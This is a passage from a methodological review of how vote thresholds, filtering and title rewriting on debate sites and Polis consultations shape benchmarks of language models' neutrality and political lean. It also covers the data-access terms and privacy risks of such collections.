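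Anyone can check the claim about tax against published rates. An even vote on it shows that many voters are wrong, and a model that rejects it may simply know the rates. This is less of a problem for Chuang and colleagues, who study how opinions change in discussion, since people change their minds about facts as well. In a test of political lean, such a claim would measure knowledge as well as opinion. Factual claims can still be useful there if researchers score them separately, because errors that mostly favored one party would show a lean.

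Comparing experts with the public helps to identify settled facts. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues used two surveys from 2014, one of US adults and one of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Of the scientists, 98% said that humans and other living things have evolved over time, which puts contention among them at about 0.08. But 31% of US adults said that living things have existed in their present form since the beginning, so evolution is contested among American adults even though scientists regard it as settled. On fracking, contention was about the same in both groups. The question was whether people favoured or opposed its increased use, and knowing the risks doesn't settle how to weigh them against cheaper energy.

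Some claims combine facts and values. A voter may oppose compulsory vaccination because they think vaccines are dangerous, which is a factual error, or because they think parents should decide. The vote is the same in both cases, so we can only tell whether the voter disagrees about facts or values by reading their reasons, if the site has them.

### The No-Consensus Benchmark

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) filtered ten existing datasets to build the No-Consensus Benchmark, which tests whether language models stay neutral where people disagree. It has about 900 items, each with two possible answers. As a general rule, they dropped items on which more than 70% of people gave the same answer. They chose this limit to keep enough items while still requiring substantial disagreement, and the paper doesn't test other limits.

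They could apply a rule of this kind directly to only four of the datasets, which supply about a third of the items. Two consist of short stories about moral choices or causation. Each story has 25 yes-or-no answers, so it counted as contested only if at most 17 people gave the same answer. In the third, people chose which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of events, and each item has 100 answers. The fourth comes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and from it they kept items on which at least ten annotators split evenly.

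The other datasets have no such record of people's answers. For a collection of social norms, Radharapu and colleagues used a label for how much agreement to expect. Elsewhere they relied largely on the source's reputation. They sampled 100 topics from ProCon because it covers public controversies, and took "Are there parallel universes?" from a list of unsolved problems. They had a language model write 100 questions of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and curated them. They acknowledge that people may disagree about whether some questions, such as "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?", have a consensus.

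The study tested five models in several roles. When answering a question, the models could agree, disagree or call it debatable. When judging, they read a short argument for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and either compared the two or scored each from 0 to 10. In debates, two copies of a model argued over three rounds and a third chose a winner or declared a tie. The ProCon results are the most relevant to debate sites. The table gives the percentage of neutral outcomes, which are answers of "debatable", ties and equal scores.

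| Model | Answering | Comparing two arguments | Scoring each argument | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 0 | 32 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 0 | 26 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 30 | 38 |

The models were almost always neutral when answering and much less so when judging. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that training for balanced answers may create only a "facade of neutrality". The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because a judge may prefer an argument for how well it is written rather than for the position it takes. When they read the transcripts, they found that the models prioritized the quality of reasoning and presentation. Votes on Debate.org have the same problem when voters reward the better debater. The scoring also counts an 8 against a 7 as taking a side,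 and the average gap between the two scores was only about one point. However, each judge's rate of ties barely changed with the model that had written the arguments. Radharapu and colleagues report that, averaged over all the datasets, GPT-4o declared ties in 33% to 40% of debates and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8% to 11%.

The high neutrality of the answers also depended on the prompt. When GPT-4o answered freely, without an explicit neutral option, its neutrality rate fell from 94% to 78% on ProCon and from 85% to 31% on a set of questions with conflicting evidence online. The people who supplied the human data had no neutral option either. In *MillStone*, which also uses ProCon, every model tested on the full set gave "pro" answers more than half the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 79% of the time, though it was neutral on 96% of ProCon topics in the No-Consensus Benchmark. The question format probably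 explains much of the difference.

The models' neutrality did not closely follow how divided people were. Llama 3.1 70B called 94% of the ProCon topics debatable but only 8% of the items about competing hypotheses, on which up to 100 people had been measurably split. The models may be able to detect famously controversial subjects but not where people disagree. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. *Clash of Languages*, a study of 11 models and 14 topics in 16 languages, found that political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, so a result in English may not hold in other languages.

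### Choosing statements without votes

Editors can choose controversies by following public debate, as ProCon's do. Their lists avoid joke votes and obscure subjects, and the issues are usually clearly stated. But listing an issue doesn't show how many people are on each side or guarantee that different models will answer it differently. In *MillStone*, the models gave nearly the same pattern of answers on 26 of the 107 ProCon issues.

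Researchers can also ask people to rate how controversial a question is. For DELPHI, Sun and colleagues had five annotators rate each of 29,201 Quora questions on how likely it was to provoke strong emotion and how likely people were to hold diverse and opposing opinions about it. The annotators had in mind the general public of the "Western world". The 2,281 questions (about 8%) that averaged at least 4.0 on both ratings counted as controversial.

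These ratings are the annotators' predictions of disagreement rather than records of it, and the annotators often differed. Their agreement was about 0.35, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The emotion requirement also excludes questions that divide people without upsetting them, such as which breed of dog is most cheerful. Excluding these questions is sensible for studying how chatbots handle controversy, but it makes the label narrower than "contested".

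Labels and votes can also go out of date, and Sun and colleagues suggest giving labels an expiry date. In Gallup polls, fewer than 20% of Americans supported legalising marijuana in the early 1970s. Contention peaked when support passed 50% around 2012, then began to fall as support kept growing.

Later datasets often inherit such labels. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reuses all 2,281 controversial questions from DELPHI, adds 434 from the set with conflicting evidence online, and collects others from the web before removing duplicates. It gives "How do crop circles form?" as an example of a debatable question. One of its measures checks whether a model's answer acknowledges that the question is debatable. A model that said plainly that people make crop circles would fail this check, although the answer is correct.

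The evidence for letting a language model choose the statements is poor, although doing so would be cheaper. Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the questions to help decide which ones to give to the annotators. Of the 6,919 sampled questions it put in the most controversial category, only 831, or 12%, met the human standard. Rystrøm tested Delphi, an earlier model trained on moral judgements and unrelated to the dataset of that name, on social issues from ISideWith. Its uncertainty had no relationship with how divided the site's users were, and it was usually confident either way. Newer models may do better, but the choice would still be partly circular, since a model would be selecting statements that models already recognise as controversial.

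### Whether one site's split matters

A sceptic could say that when Debate.org's members split evenly on a statement, as they probably do on "God exists", this shows only that some of those members disagree. A larger site wouldn't necessarily be more representative. ISideWith has millions of respondents, but Rystrøm still considers them probably unrepresentative, because people who use online platforms tend to be younger, richer and better educated than the general population.

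How serious this is depends on why the vote is even. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another accept a claim. A site with equal numbers of each will show a 50/50 split, while a country where the first group makes up three-quarters of the population will split 70/30. If the first group makes up nine-tenths, the split is 82/18, which exceeds the 0.7 limit. A claim that half of each group accepts stays at 50/50 whatever the mix. Statements on which the groups disagree are the most useful for detecting political lean, but their vote shares also depend most on who joined the site.

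The objection is not decisive for many purposes. A researcher who wants to know which side a model takes needs claims that have real supporters on both sides, and sincere votes from a few hundred people are decent evidence of that. The exact split matters mainly for comparisons with the public, which need a survey anyway. If the test set is large, a survey on a random sample of its statements would at least show how often an even split on the site also appears among other people.

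That check should include some statements that the balance filter removed. If a site has few religious members, a claim about prayer in schools may get a lopsided vote there even though it divides the country. The filter would drop the claim, and a researcher who surveyed only the remaining statements would never find the mistake.

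## How vote thresholds change the set of statements

If 500 people vote on a claim and half agree, the voters are clearly divided. A 50% share from only two voters is much weaker evidence of division, because the next ten might all disagree. Researchers set vote thresholds to deal with this, and the threshold they choose strongly affects which statements end up in the test.

### What each filter keeps

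A minimum-vote filter selects for attention rather than disagreement, because it is based only on the number of votes. With a minimum of ten, it keeps a claim that 200 members unanimously reject and drops one that splits nine voters five to four. Its main use is to make vote shares reliable enough for a second filter.

A balance filter sets an upper limit on the larger side's share, t from the previous section. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models summarise debatable questions, applied one to Debatepedia, a wiki whose editors listed sources for and against each position. The study dropped questions with fewer than five sources or with more than 75% of the sources on one side, leaving 183. This filter counted sources, but the rule works the same way for votes.

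A margin filter keeps items with a clear winner. Studies of debates usually define a clear winner by the lead in votes rather than the share of votes. If the lead must be more than two votes, a debate that ends 52 to 48 passes and one that ends 6 to 4 does not, although the first is closer to even. A margin filter is not the exact opposite of a balance filter, since a 7–3 vote passes both this filter and a balance filter with a limit of 70%.

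Percentage limits also give odd results when there are few votes. Under a 70% limit, a 2–1 vote passes because its larger side has 67%, but a 5–2 vote fails at 71%. The researcher also has to decide which votes count toward the minimum. Ties should be left out, because if six of a debate's ten voters chose a tie, only four votes show how opinion divides.

### How lopsided statements get through

Suppose 20% of the statements on a site divide its members evenly, and the other 80% split them 80/20. A researcher wants the evenly divided statements and keeps every statement whose larger side has at most 70% of the votes. If each statement has ten votes, the researcher keeps it if three to seven voters agree with it.

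If members are evenly split on a statement, all 1,024 possible sequences of ten votes are equally likely. Of these, 120 + 210 + 252 + 210 + 120 = 912 have three to seven votes in agreement, so the statement passes 89% of the time. If 80% of members accept a statement, the chance that exactly k of ten voters agree is C(10,k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10−k), where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from ten. Adding this up for k from three to seven gives a 32% chance of passing. The chance is the same if 80% reject the statement.

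In a pool of 1,000 statements, about 178 of the 200 even ones and about 258 of the 800 lopsided ones pass. So 59% of the 436 statements in the "contested" set are lopsided. With 100 votes each, almost all the even statements pass but only about nine lopsided ones do, making up 4% of the set.

| Votes per statement | Even statements that pass | Lopsided statements that pass | Lopsided share of the filtered set |
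|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 48% | 72% |
| 5 | 63% | 26% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% | 59% |
| 25 | 96% | 11% | 31% |
| 50 | over 99% | 6% | 20% |
| 100 | over 99% | 1% | 4% |

With three votes per statement, the filter has little effect, since 80% of the statements were lopsided to begin with. The row for 25 votes matches the rule Radharapu and colleagues used for their short stories. If their source had the same mix as this invented site, almost a third of the stories they kept would be lopsided.

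Lowering the limit helps less than adding votes. With 10 votes, lowering the limit from 70% to 60% reduces the share of lopsided statements from 59% to 42%, but it also removes about a third of the even statements. Keeping the limit at 70% and going from 10 votes to 25 leaves a smaller share of lopsided statements and removes only 4% of the even ones.

The results also depend on how many of the site's statements are lopsided, and by how much. If half of the statements were evenly split, only 27% of the set filtered on ten votes would be lopsided. If the lopsided statements split 75/25 instead of 80/20, they would make up 37% of the filtered set even with 100 votes each, because 75% is close to the limit. Including these statements is a less serious error, since a claim that a quarter of people reject is nearly contested. The calculation also assumes that people vote independently. If early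 votes influence later ones, 100 votes carry less information than the 100 independent votes assumed in the table.

### Intervals and shrinkage

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a vote share is. The Wilson interval is a standard choice when there are few votes. For an observed share p̂ among n votes, it runs between the two values of

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

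where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 7 of 10 voters agree, the interval runs from 40% to 89%. Most people like those voters might reject the claim, or nearly all of them might accept it. If 70 of 100 agree, the interval is 60% to 78%. Neither interval says anything about people unlike the site's voters.

A cautious researcher could keep a statement only if its whole interval lies between 30% and 70%. A statement with an even split would need about 20 votes to qualify, and one with a 60/40 split would need about 80. Most formal debates on Debate.org have far fewer votes. A more lenient rule would keep a statement if any part of its interval lies in that range. At low vote counts, this would let in almost everything, even a statement on which nine of ten voters agree, because its interval starts at 60%.

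Shrinkage is an alternative to a fixed vote threshold. It moves a statement's observed share of agreement toward the site average, and moves it less as votes accumulate. In a simple version, the adjusted share is (k + mμ)/(n + m), where k of n voters agreed, μ is the average share on the site, and m is the number of votes the average counts as. If μ is 80% and m is 10, an observed share of 60% becomes 73% with 5 voters, 70% with 10, and 62% with 100.

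This version can fail badly when the average is close to 50%. If a site's members overwhelmingly accept half the claims and overwhelmingly reject the rest, the average is 50% even though none of the claims is contested. The fewer votes one of these claims has, the more contested the formula makes it look. If only three people vote on a claim and all agree, the formula turns their 100% into 62%, which is below a 70% limit, so the claim is counted as contested.

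It is safer to estimate the probability that a statement is contested. On the invented site, an even statement with ten votes splits 7–3 in either direction 23% of the time, and a lopsided one 20% of the time. A 7–3 vote is therefore weak evidence of which kind a statement is. Because lopsided statements are four times as common as even ones, only 22% of the statements with a 7–3 vote are even, compared with 52% for a 6–4 vote and 70% for a 5–5 vote. A researcher could use these probabilities as weights when averaging a model's answers, so a 7–3 statement would count about a third as much as a 5–5 one.

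On a real site nobody knows the mix in advance, but sparse votes can help to estimate it. A researcher can count how often the two voters disagree in debates with exactly two votes. On the invented site they would disagree 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 32% ≈ 36% of the time, compared with 50% if every statement were even. Two votes are weak evidence about one debate, but pairs from thousands of debates would give a good estimate of the average level of disagreement. The researcher would need debates with more votes to tell whether that average comes from a few even statements or many mildly lopsided ones.

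A more ambitious method estimates the voters and the statements together. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, adapted a model from educational testing, which separates students' ability from question difficulty. The probability of a positive response is σ(αφ − β), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. In studies of legislatures, α is a legislator's ideology, φ is how strongly a bill divides legislators by ideology, and β is how hard the bill is to vote for, regardless of ideology. Kornilova and colleagues predicted φ and β from features of the debaters and their text, and penalised large values, which has an effect similar to shrinkage.

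Kornilova and colleagues modelled which debater each voter gave more points to, but the method could also be applied to votes on the claim, where it would help distinguish two kinds of even split. If φ and β are both zero, every voter has a 50% chance of agreeing. If φ is 2 and β is zero, voters with an α of 1 agree 88% of the time and voters with an α of −1 agree 12% of the time. A site with equal numbers of these two kinds of voter would show a 50% vote share in both cases, but only the second statement divides people by ideology. The main drawback is that the method requires people who have voted many times. Kornilova and colleagues used only the 1,131 voters who had responded to at least ten debates.

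### Filters in published studies

Most published filters for Debate.org come from research on persuasion or debating skill. Rescala and colleagues wanted political debates that language models could judge. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) tests whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can pick the winner of a debate. *GRASP* (2026) ranks arguments by how well they withstand the other arguments in a debate, and tests whether the scores predict which side voters found more convincing.

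| Study | Vote rule | Other conditions | Debates used | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescala and colleagues | at least 3 votes | politics only; at least 300 tokens and two complete rounds; debaters wrote similar amounts | 833 | 1.1% |
| Durmus and Cardie | at least 5 voters; no ties | no forfeits; at least three rounds, with 20 sentences per debater in each | 1,635 | 2.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | lead of more than 2 votes | no forfeits; three to five rounds | 1,500 | 1.9% |
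| *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* | lead of at least 2 votes | no forfeits; no very long rounds | 2,606 | 3.4% |
| Kornilova and colleagues | at least 5 points; no ties | no forfeits; at least three rounds and 100 words per side; six subject categories; at least one frequent voter | 6,320 | 8.1% |
| *GRASP* | at least 5 votes; no ties | no forfeits; at least two rounds; known outcome | 6,967 | 8.9% |

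Liu and colleagues sampled their 1,500 debates from a larger set that met their conditions. Rescala and colleagues found another 199 debates that met their own conditions, but discarded them as trolling, unrelated to politics or impossible to turn into a clear claim.

The vote minimum explains only some of the losses. Rescala and colleagues have the lowest minimum but the smallest set, mainly because they also restricted the subject, length and form of the debates. *GRASP* reports how many debates each step removed. From 78,376 debates, the first step removed 2,484 that had fewer than two rounds. The minimum of five votes then removed 64,509 (85%) of the remaining debates. Forfeits removed another 3,691, unknown outcomes 189 and ties 536.

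A minimum of five votes removes most of the corpus, and in the worked example five votes were still far too few for a balance filter to work well. A minimum of 50 or 100 would leave only a small fraction of the site's formal debates. This is a strong reason to look for contested statements elsewhere. The opinion polls that Plenz and colleagues collected drew far more answers each. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) analyses 119 Polis consultations, each with at least 100 voters, and finds a median of about 79 votes per statement. Some of those votes are probably passes rather than agreement or disagreement, but a balance filter would still work much better there.

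Kornilova and colleagues require a debate to have at least five points, not five votes. One voter can award up to seven points, so a debate can qualify with a single voter, and people who reuse the set can't assume that each debate had at least five.

#### Why margin filters suit persuasion research

A study of what makes a debater win can't use tied debates, because they have no winner to predict. If a debate ended 5–4, one more voter could have tied it, so a model trained on the result might be learning from chance. Dropping close debates makes the labels more reliable, and the researchers lose little because they are not interested in close debates for their own sake.

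The margins these studies require are still small. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* treats a lead of two votes as significant because debates have eight votes on average. If eight people each chose a side by coin toss, one side would lead by two or more votes 73% of the time. A lead of more than two, as Liu and colleagues require, would occur 29% of the time. Both rules remove ties and near-ties, but neither comes close to ruling out a win by chance.

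A researcher studying opinions wants the statements with close votes. Suppose the votes on the invented site record opinions on the claim, and each statement has ten votes. Requiring a lead of more than two votes removes 66% of the even statements but only 12% of the lopsided ones, so the even share of the set falls from 20% to 9%. With 100 votes each, the same rule removes 24% of the even statements, because a random lead of three or more is common when many people vote. A margin filter is therefore most likely to remove contested statements with few votes.

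The damage is harder to predict on Debate.org, because these studies measure the margin in points or in votes for the more convincing debater. The invented preschool debate described earlier, with a 6–2 vote on arguments and a 3–7 vote on the claim, would pass both Liu and colleagues' margin filter and a balance filter with a 70% limit.

The winners in the filtered sets also reflect the format of the debates. Con won 59% of the debates in *GRASP*. In the data of Liu and colleagues, Con won 63% of three-round debates, 55% of four-round debates and 62% of five-round debates, which they think is because Con often speaks last. Guessing that the last speaker won was right 68% of the time. A researcher who treated these results as opinions would conclude that members tend to reject whatever claim they are shown, but speaking order may explain much of Con's lead.

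Researchers looking for contested statements should therefore start from the full corpus, not these ready-made sets, and apply their own filters to the votes on each claim.

### What a high minimum removes

Raising the minimum number of votes changes which kinds of statements are included, even if it makes the shares more reliable, because people choose what to vote on. Durmus and Cardie report that politics, religion and society are the most common categories in Debate.org's mainly American corpus. A high minimum will probably increase the proportion of famous American controversies further, since most members already have a view on them.

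Suppose a site has 100 debates on abortion and 100 on housing. If 40 of the abortion debates and 4 of the housing debates have at least 20 votes, a minimum of 20 raises abortion's share from 50% to 91%. The researcher would have 40 versions of much the same question and almost no evidence on housing. Rescala and colleagues used a low minimum, and abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment still account for about 15% of the 833 political debates they kept.

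A high minimum number of votes probably also favors provocative titles. "Religion is a mental illness" is likely to draw more voters than "Churches should publish their accounts", even if members are more evenly divided on the second. The test set would then contain more offensive statements as well as more popular ones, and a model might decline to answer because of the wording rather than the subject.

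A minimum vote count on a debate site also tends to drop recent subjects. On a site that keeps voting open, a claim from 2012 has had years longer to collect votes than one from last month. Debate.org closed because of low activity, so a high minimum there probably favours claims from its busy years over those from its last ones. Statements in a Polis consultation differ in age by only days or weeks (the median consultation in *It Takes Three to Converse* ran for 11 days), but early ones still have more time to collect votes.

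This selection of famous controversies may make models look more neutral than they would on the full range of subjects. Developers probably put more work into balanced answers on abortion than on zoning rules, and training data also contains many more arguments about abortion. Such an effect would fit the No-Consensus Benchmark results, in which Llama 3.1 70B was far more neutral on ProCon topics than on obscure items.

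There are several ways to limit the problem:

- Set the minimum separately for each subject, for example by taking the tenth of debates with the most votes in each category. The vote shares in quiet categories will be less reliable, so the researcher should report them separately.
- Cap the number of statements on one subject, so that abortion cannot supply 40 of them.
- Pool the votes from debates on the same claim. Lee and colleagues count 68,900 different titles among 78,376 debates, so some titles recur. The gain from exact repeats is modest, and the researcher has to check that Pro defended the same position each time.
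- Collect new votes on the site's statements through a survey.

Surveying people about each statement is the most reliable option. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) took candidate topics from ProCon, the Debate.org corpus and a list of practice topics for school debaters. To narrow the list, the researchers surveyed crowdworkers in the United States and measured, among other things, how unanimous opinion was on each topic and how much people knew about it. A survey like this collects as many responses to a claim about zoning as to one about abortion. But every statement costs money, so a survey suits a set of a few hundred better than one of 60,000.

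New votes also help when most statements on a site attract agreement. In the consultations covered by *It Takes Three to Converse*, 21,432 statements had at least ten votes from people other than the author, and 82% of them drew more agreement than disagreement. That figure includes statements with 51% support, so it doesn't show how many are lopsided. If lopsided statements are common and evenly split ones are rare, as in the worked example, misclassifying even a small share of the lopsided statements as evenly split can produce more errors than there are evenly split statements.

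### Whether the threshold changes the measured opinions

No published study appears to have varied a vote threshold on debate-site statements and then measured the same models' opinions again. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested other choices, such as prompt wording, language and answer format. The choice of statements can also affect the results. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) scored the same models on the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. GPT-3.5 gave opposite responses to two items about government assistance, one from each test, apparently because the items framed the issue differently.

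The closest evidence comes from studies that sort items by how much people agree. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) compared advice from four models with comments on a Reddit forum about relationships. For one analysis, he selected posts where at least 70% of the substantial, well-rated comments used language about leaving the relationship. When he varied that threshold, the gap between the human and model advice grew from 0.17 at 50% to 0.22 at 60%, 0.30 at 70% and 0.34 at 80% to 90%.

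The models recommended leaving less often than people did at every threshold, but the size of the gap doubled over the range. Some of that increase comes from the method itself. A higher threshold selects posts on which people were more likely to say "leave", so the gap would grow even if the models gave the same advice on every post. Van Nuenen also selected posts by how far the top comment dominated the thread's votes, and found that this alone did not predict a larger gap.

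Other work finds that models differ more from people where people disagree more with each other. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 1,618 moral dilemmas from Reddit with an average of 32 human judgements each. They asked each model for as many judgements of each dilemma as people had given, and took the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. For the GPT models, the average difference was about 0.25 overall and 0.34 on the most evenly divided dilemmas. The models often gave the same judgement almost every time, usually "acceptable". A model that always gives the same judgement will differ by 0.5 from an evenly divided group, but by only 0.1 from a group in which 90% agree with it.

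*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also reports that models match the human majority less often as the majority shrinks. When fewer than nine in ten annotators agreed, larger and closed models had match rates in the low-to-mid 80% range. Smaller models were often only slightly better than chance.

Whether a tighter balance filter increases or reduces the difference between models and people therefore depends on what a study measures. It would probably increase the difference between a model's near-constant answers and people's divided ones. It might reduce the difference in a study like van Nuenen's, where the models differed most from people when people agreed with one another.

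Too few votes can also make a model seem to differ from the public when it doesn't. Suppose half the public agrees with a statement, and a model agrees with it half the time. If the researcher estimates the public's share from ten votes, the estimate will be off by about 12 percentage points on average, and the model will appear to differ from the public by that much. With 100 votes, the average error is about 4 points.

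#### A direct test

A researcher could measure the effect of thresholds without running the models again for each one. They would collect every usable statement, along with the votes on the claim itself rather than on the debaters. Each model would answer each statement several times, with varied wording, since *Navigating the digital spectrum* warns that a single pass may be unreliable. The researcher could then apply, say, minimums of 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 votes and limits of 60%, 70% and 80% to the same answers. Across the 15 overlapping sets this gives, they could compare each model's political lean, its rate of neutral answers and its rank among the models.

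A smaller set will produce different results by chance alone, so each filtered set needs to be compared with random sets of the same size. The mix of subjects will also change with the threshold. A model may look more left-wing at a minimum of 50 votes because a larger share of the remaining statements are about abortion. Reweighting the results so that each subject counts equally at every threshold would show how much of the change comes from the mix of subjects.

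A second test would isolate the effect of having few votes. The researcher would take statements with at least 100 votes, such as those from the larger Polis consultations, and pick ten of each statement's votes at random. They would apply the balance filter once using only the ten votes and once using all the votes, then compare the models' results on the two sets of statements. Both sets come from the same pool of popular statements, so the vote minimum can't have changed the subjects. Repeating the draw many times would show how much the result varies by chance.

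The effect could be large. Suppose a model gives neutral answers to 80% of even statements and 20% of lopsided ones. In the worked example, it would be neutral on 45% of the "contested" statements chosen using ten votes each, and on 77% of those chosen using 100 votes each. Researchers would therefore report that the model usually takes sides on contested questions if they used the first set, and that it usually stays neutral if they used the second.

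The effect could also be small, since a model will give similar results on both sets if its answers don't depend on how divided people are. Until someone runs the test, researchers can at least report their main results at two or three thresholds, along with the number of statements and the mix of topics at each.

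## Collecting, cleaning and rewording the statements

A vote filter can only select from the statements a researcher has collected, and a model responds only to the wording it is given. The collection and the wording both depend on decisions unrelated to votes.

### Live sites and archives

The easiest way to collect statements from a live site is to crawl its list of popular discussions, as Ghafouri and colleagues did with Kialo. Like a high vote minimum, the site's ranking favours famous controversies. But a researcher can vary a vote minimum, while few outsiders know exactly how a site ranks its discussions.

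The date of collection matters too. To find politically active commenters on Reddit, Lee and colleagues collected the month's 1,000 most popular posts from each of two partisan communities on 14 September 2024, less than eight weeks before a US presidential election. The same crawl in a quieter month would probably have found different subjects. A researcher who wants a site's full range of subjects could group its discussions by subject, sample at random from each group, and repeat the crawl a few months later.

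Crawls also miss whatever moderators have already removed. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, each community has its own rules, and its moderators do most of the enforcement. Two communities whose members hold the same opinions can therefore yield different statements because their moderators differ.

Since Debate.org closed, researchers have had to rely on archives of it. An archive doesn't change, so two teams can start from the same titles and votes. But nobody can collect more votes or ask the site's staff what an unclear field meant. Members can't delete anything from it either. Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reports that Reddit wants businesses to agree not to archive content that users have deleted, but someone with a copy of a closed site can't tell what its members would have deleted by now.

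### What the terms of use allow

Researchers don't automatically have permission to copy thousands of pages from a debate site, even though anyone can read most of these sites. The most prominent example is Reddit, which moved in 2023 to charge for its API, the interface through which programs request data. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that researchers would still get free access, according to Fortune (2023). Reddit published its first Public Content Policy in May 2024, and Social Media Today reports that the company promised to maintain access for researchers and for responsible non-commercial use. However, API users need a developer or research account that Reddit has approved, according to *Reddit*, an assessment of the site's data access by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ.

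Collecting the same posts by another route may not avoid these rules. Reddit (2025) sued the AI search company Perplexity and three other firms, alleging that the other three had accessed almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material within two weeks. Reddit argues in the complaint that commercial use of its content requires an agreement, however the content is accessed. This is a claim in a lawsuit, not a court ruling, but an AI company that tests its own models on Reddit posts has more reason to worry about it than a university does.

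Discourse (2026), a company that hosts forums, prohibits scraping without its written permission if the scraping exceeds normal use or violates robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated programs may visit. Forum operators can set stricter rules. Open Source Initiative's *Terms of Service* for its forum ban automated access except by public search engines, so they don't allow scraping the forum to build a test set of political claims.

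Researchers should distinguish between Kialo's two services, the public site Kialo.com and the classroom version Kialo Edu. Kialo Edu describes Kialo.com as a place for public discussions that anyone with an account can join, and promises never to share its own users' data with outsiders. According to Common Sense Media's *Kialo Edu*, schools can use the classroom version with pupils from kindergarten upwards, so some of those users are children. Classroom discussions are therefore a poor choice for a test set, even when they can be read through a link. For the public site, the safest course is to check the current terms and ask Kialo for written permission before a large crawl.

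### What members' records reveal

A researcher who only wants statements needs very little information about the people who voted on them, but the Debate.org corpus contains far more. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* shows an example of the information its models received about one member: age, sex, education, income bracket, marital status, politics and religion, followed by the member's positions in earlier debates. Someone who knew that member might recognise them from these details, even without a name.

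Deleting a member's profile doesn't solve the problem if their debates remain. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee and colleagues studied 3,511 Debate.org debaters who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. They combined everything each debater wrote in a debate into one text, which gave 22,265 texts from 18,602 debates. They had GPT-4o and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, label each text with the writer's likely party and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

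The best way to classify a person was usually to keep only the texts with that person's highest confidence rating and take the majority label. The table gives GPT-4o's macro F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that weights both parties equally. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| What GPT-4o classified | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text at a time | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A person, from non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
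| A person, from political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On Debate.org, texts about religion predicted a member's party almost as well as texts about politics did, with a score of 0.74. Texts about sports, music and fashion were less predictive. These scores mean many errors about individuals, but they would be good enough for targeting political messages at thousands of people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

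The Reddit results probably overstate the risk for ordinary users. Reddit has no field for party, so Lee and colleagues labelled people by which of the two partisan communities responded well to their comments. These people may signal their politics more than most. Debate.org members stated their own party, but those who did may also have been unusually open about it.

Votes can reveal a person's politics without any text. Lee and colleagues' earlier study built a belief space using only members' positions in debates, and found separate clusters by party and religion. A file that replaces usernames with numbers but still links each person's votes is therefore weakly anonymous at best.

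Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions or religious beliefs, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, information that people have manifestly made public themselves, and scientific research with legal safeguards. The second exception may cover a member who chose "Republican" on a public profile. It is much harder to argue that a member who only wrote about health had made their party public. The regulation covers researchers based in the EU even when the members are American.

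Researchers can avoid most of these problems by keeping only the title, subject, date and vote totals. Those who need to know how Democrats and Republicans voted can count the votes by group, discard the individual records and leave out groups with only a few voters.

### Screening and rewriting titles

To remove Debate.org titles that aren't claims, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of the 68,900 different titles could count as a human belief. It rejected 8,914 (13%), including comparisons ("Batman vs. Spiderman"), rap battles, single words, "how" questions and personal resolutions such as "I will lose this debate."

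To check the screening, three of the researchers classified 50 titles, 25 that GPT-4 had accepted and 25 that it had rejected. GPT-4's decision matched the majority's on 44 of the 50, or 88%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%.

The 88% agreement also doesn't describe the whole corpus, because half of the sample came from the 13% of titles that GPT-4 rejected. The figure for the whole corpus depends on which titles the six disagreements involved. If all six were accepted titles, 24% of the accepted titles were unsuitable, which would put about 14,400 bad titles in the final set and lower agreement across the corpus to 79%. If all six were rejected titles, the screening removed about 2,100 good ones and agreement across the corpus was 97%.

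The titles in the sample show how uneven the decisions were:

| Title | GPT-4's decision |
|---|---|
| "should gay marriage be legal?" | rejected |
| "Should gay marriage be allowed???" | accepted |
| "Nuclear power." | rejected |
| "Metal Detectors in Schools?" | accepted |
| "Should pooping be Illegal?" | accepted |

The first two are practically the same question. The last shows that a title can pass as a belief without being seriously contested, so this kind of screening can't replace a balance filter. Mistakes can also spread to other studies, since *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* uses the same screening method.

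The main drawback of screening is that it discards debates on contested subjects because of poor titles, such as "Nuclear power." Rescala and colleagues avoided this by rewriting titles by hand, turning "US Hegemony", for example, into "U.S. hegemony is desirable." Someone who reads the debate can see which side Pro took and write the claim to match, but few teams could do that for 68,900 titles.

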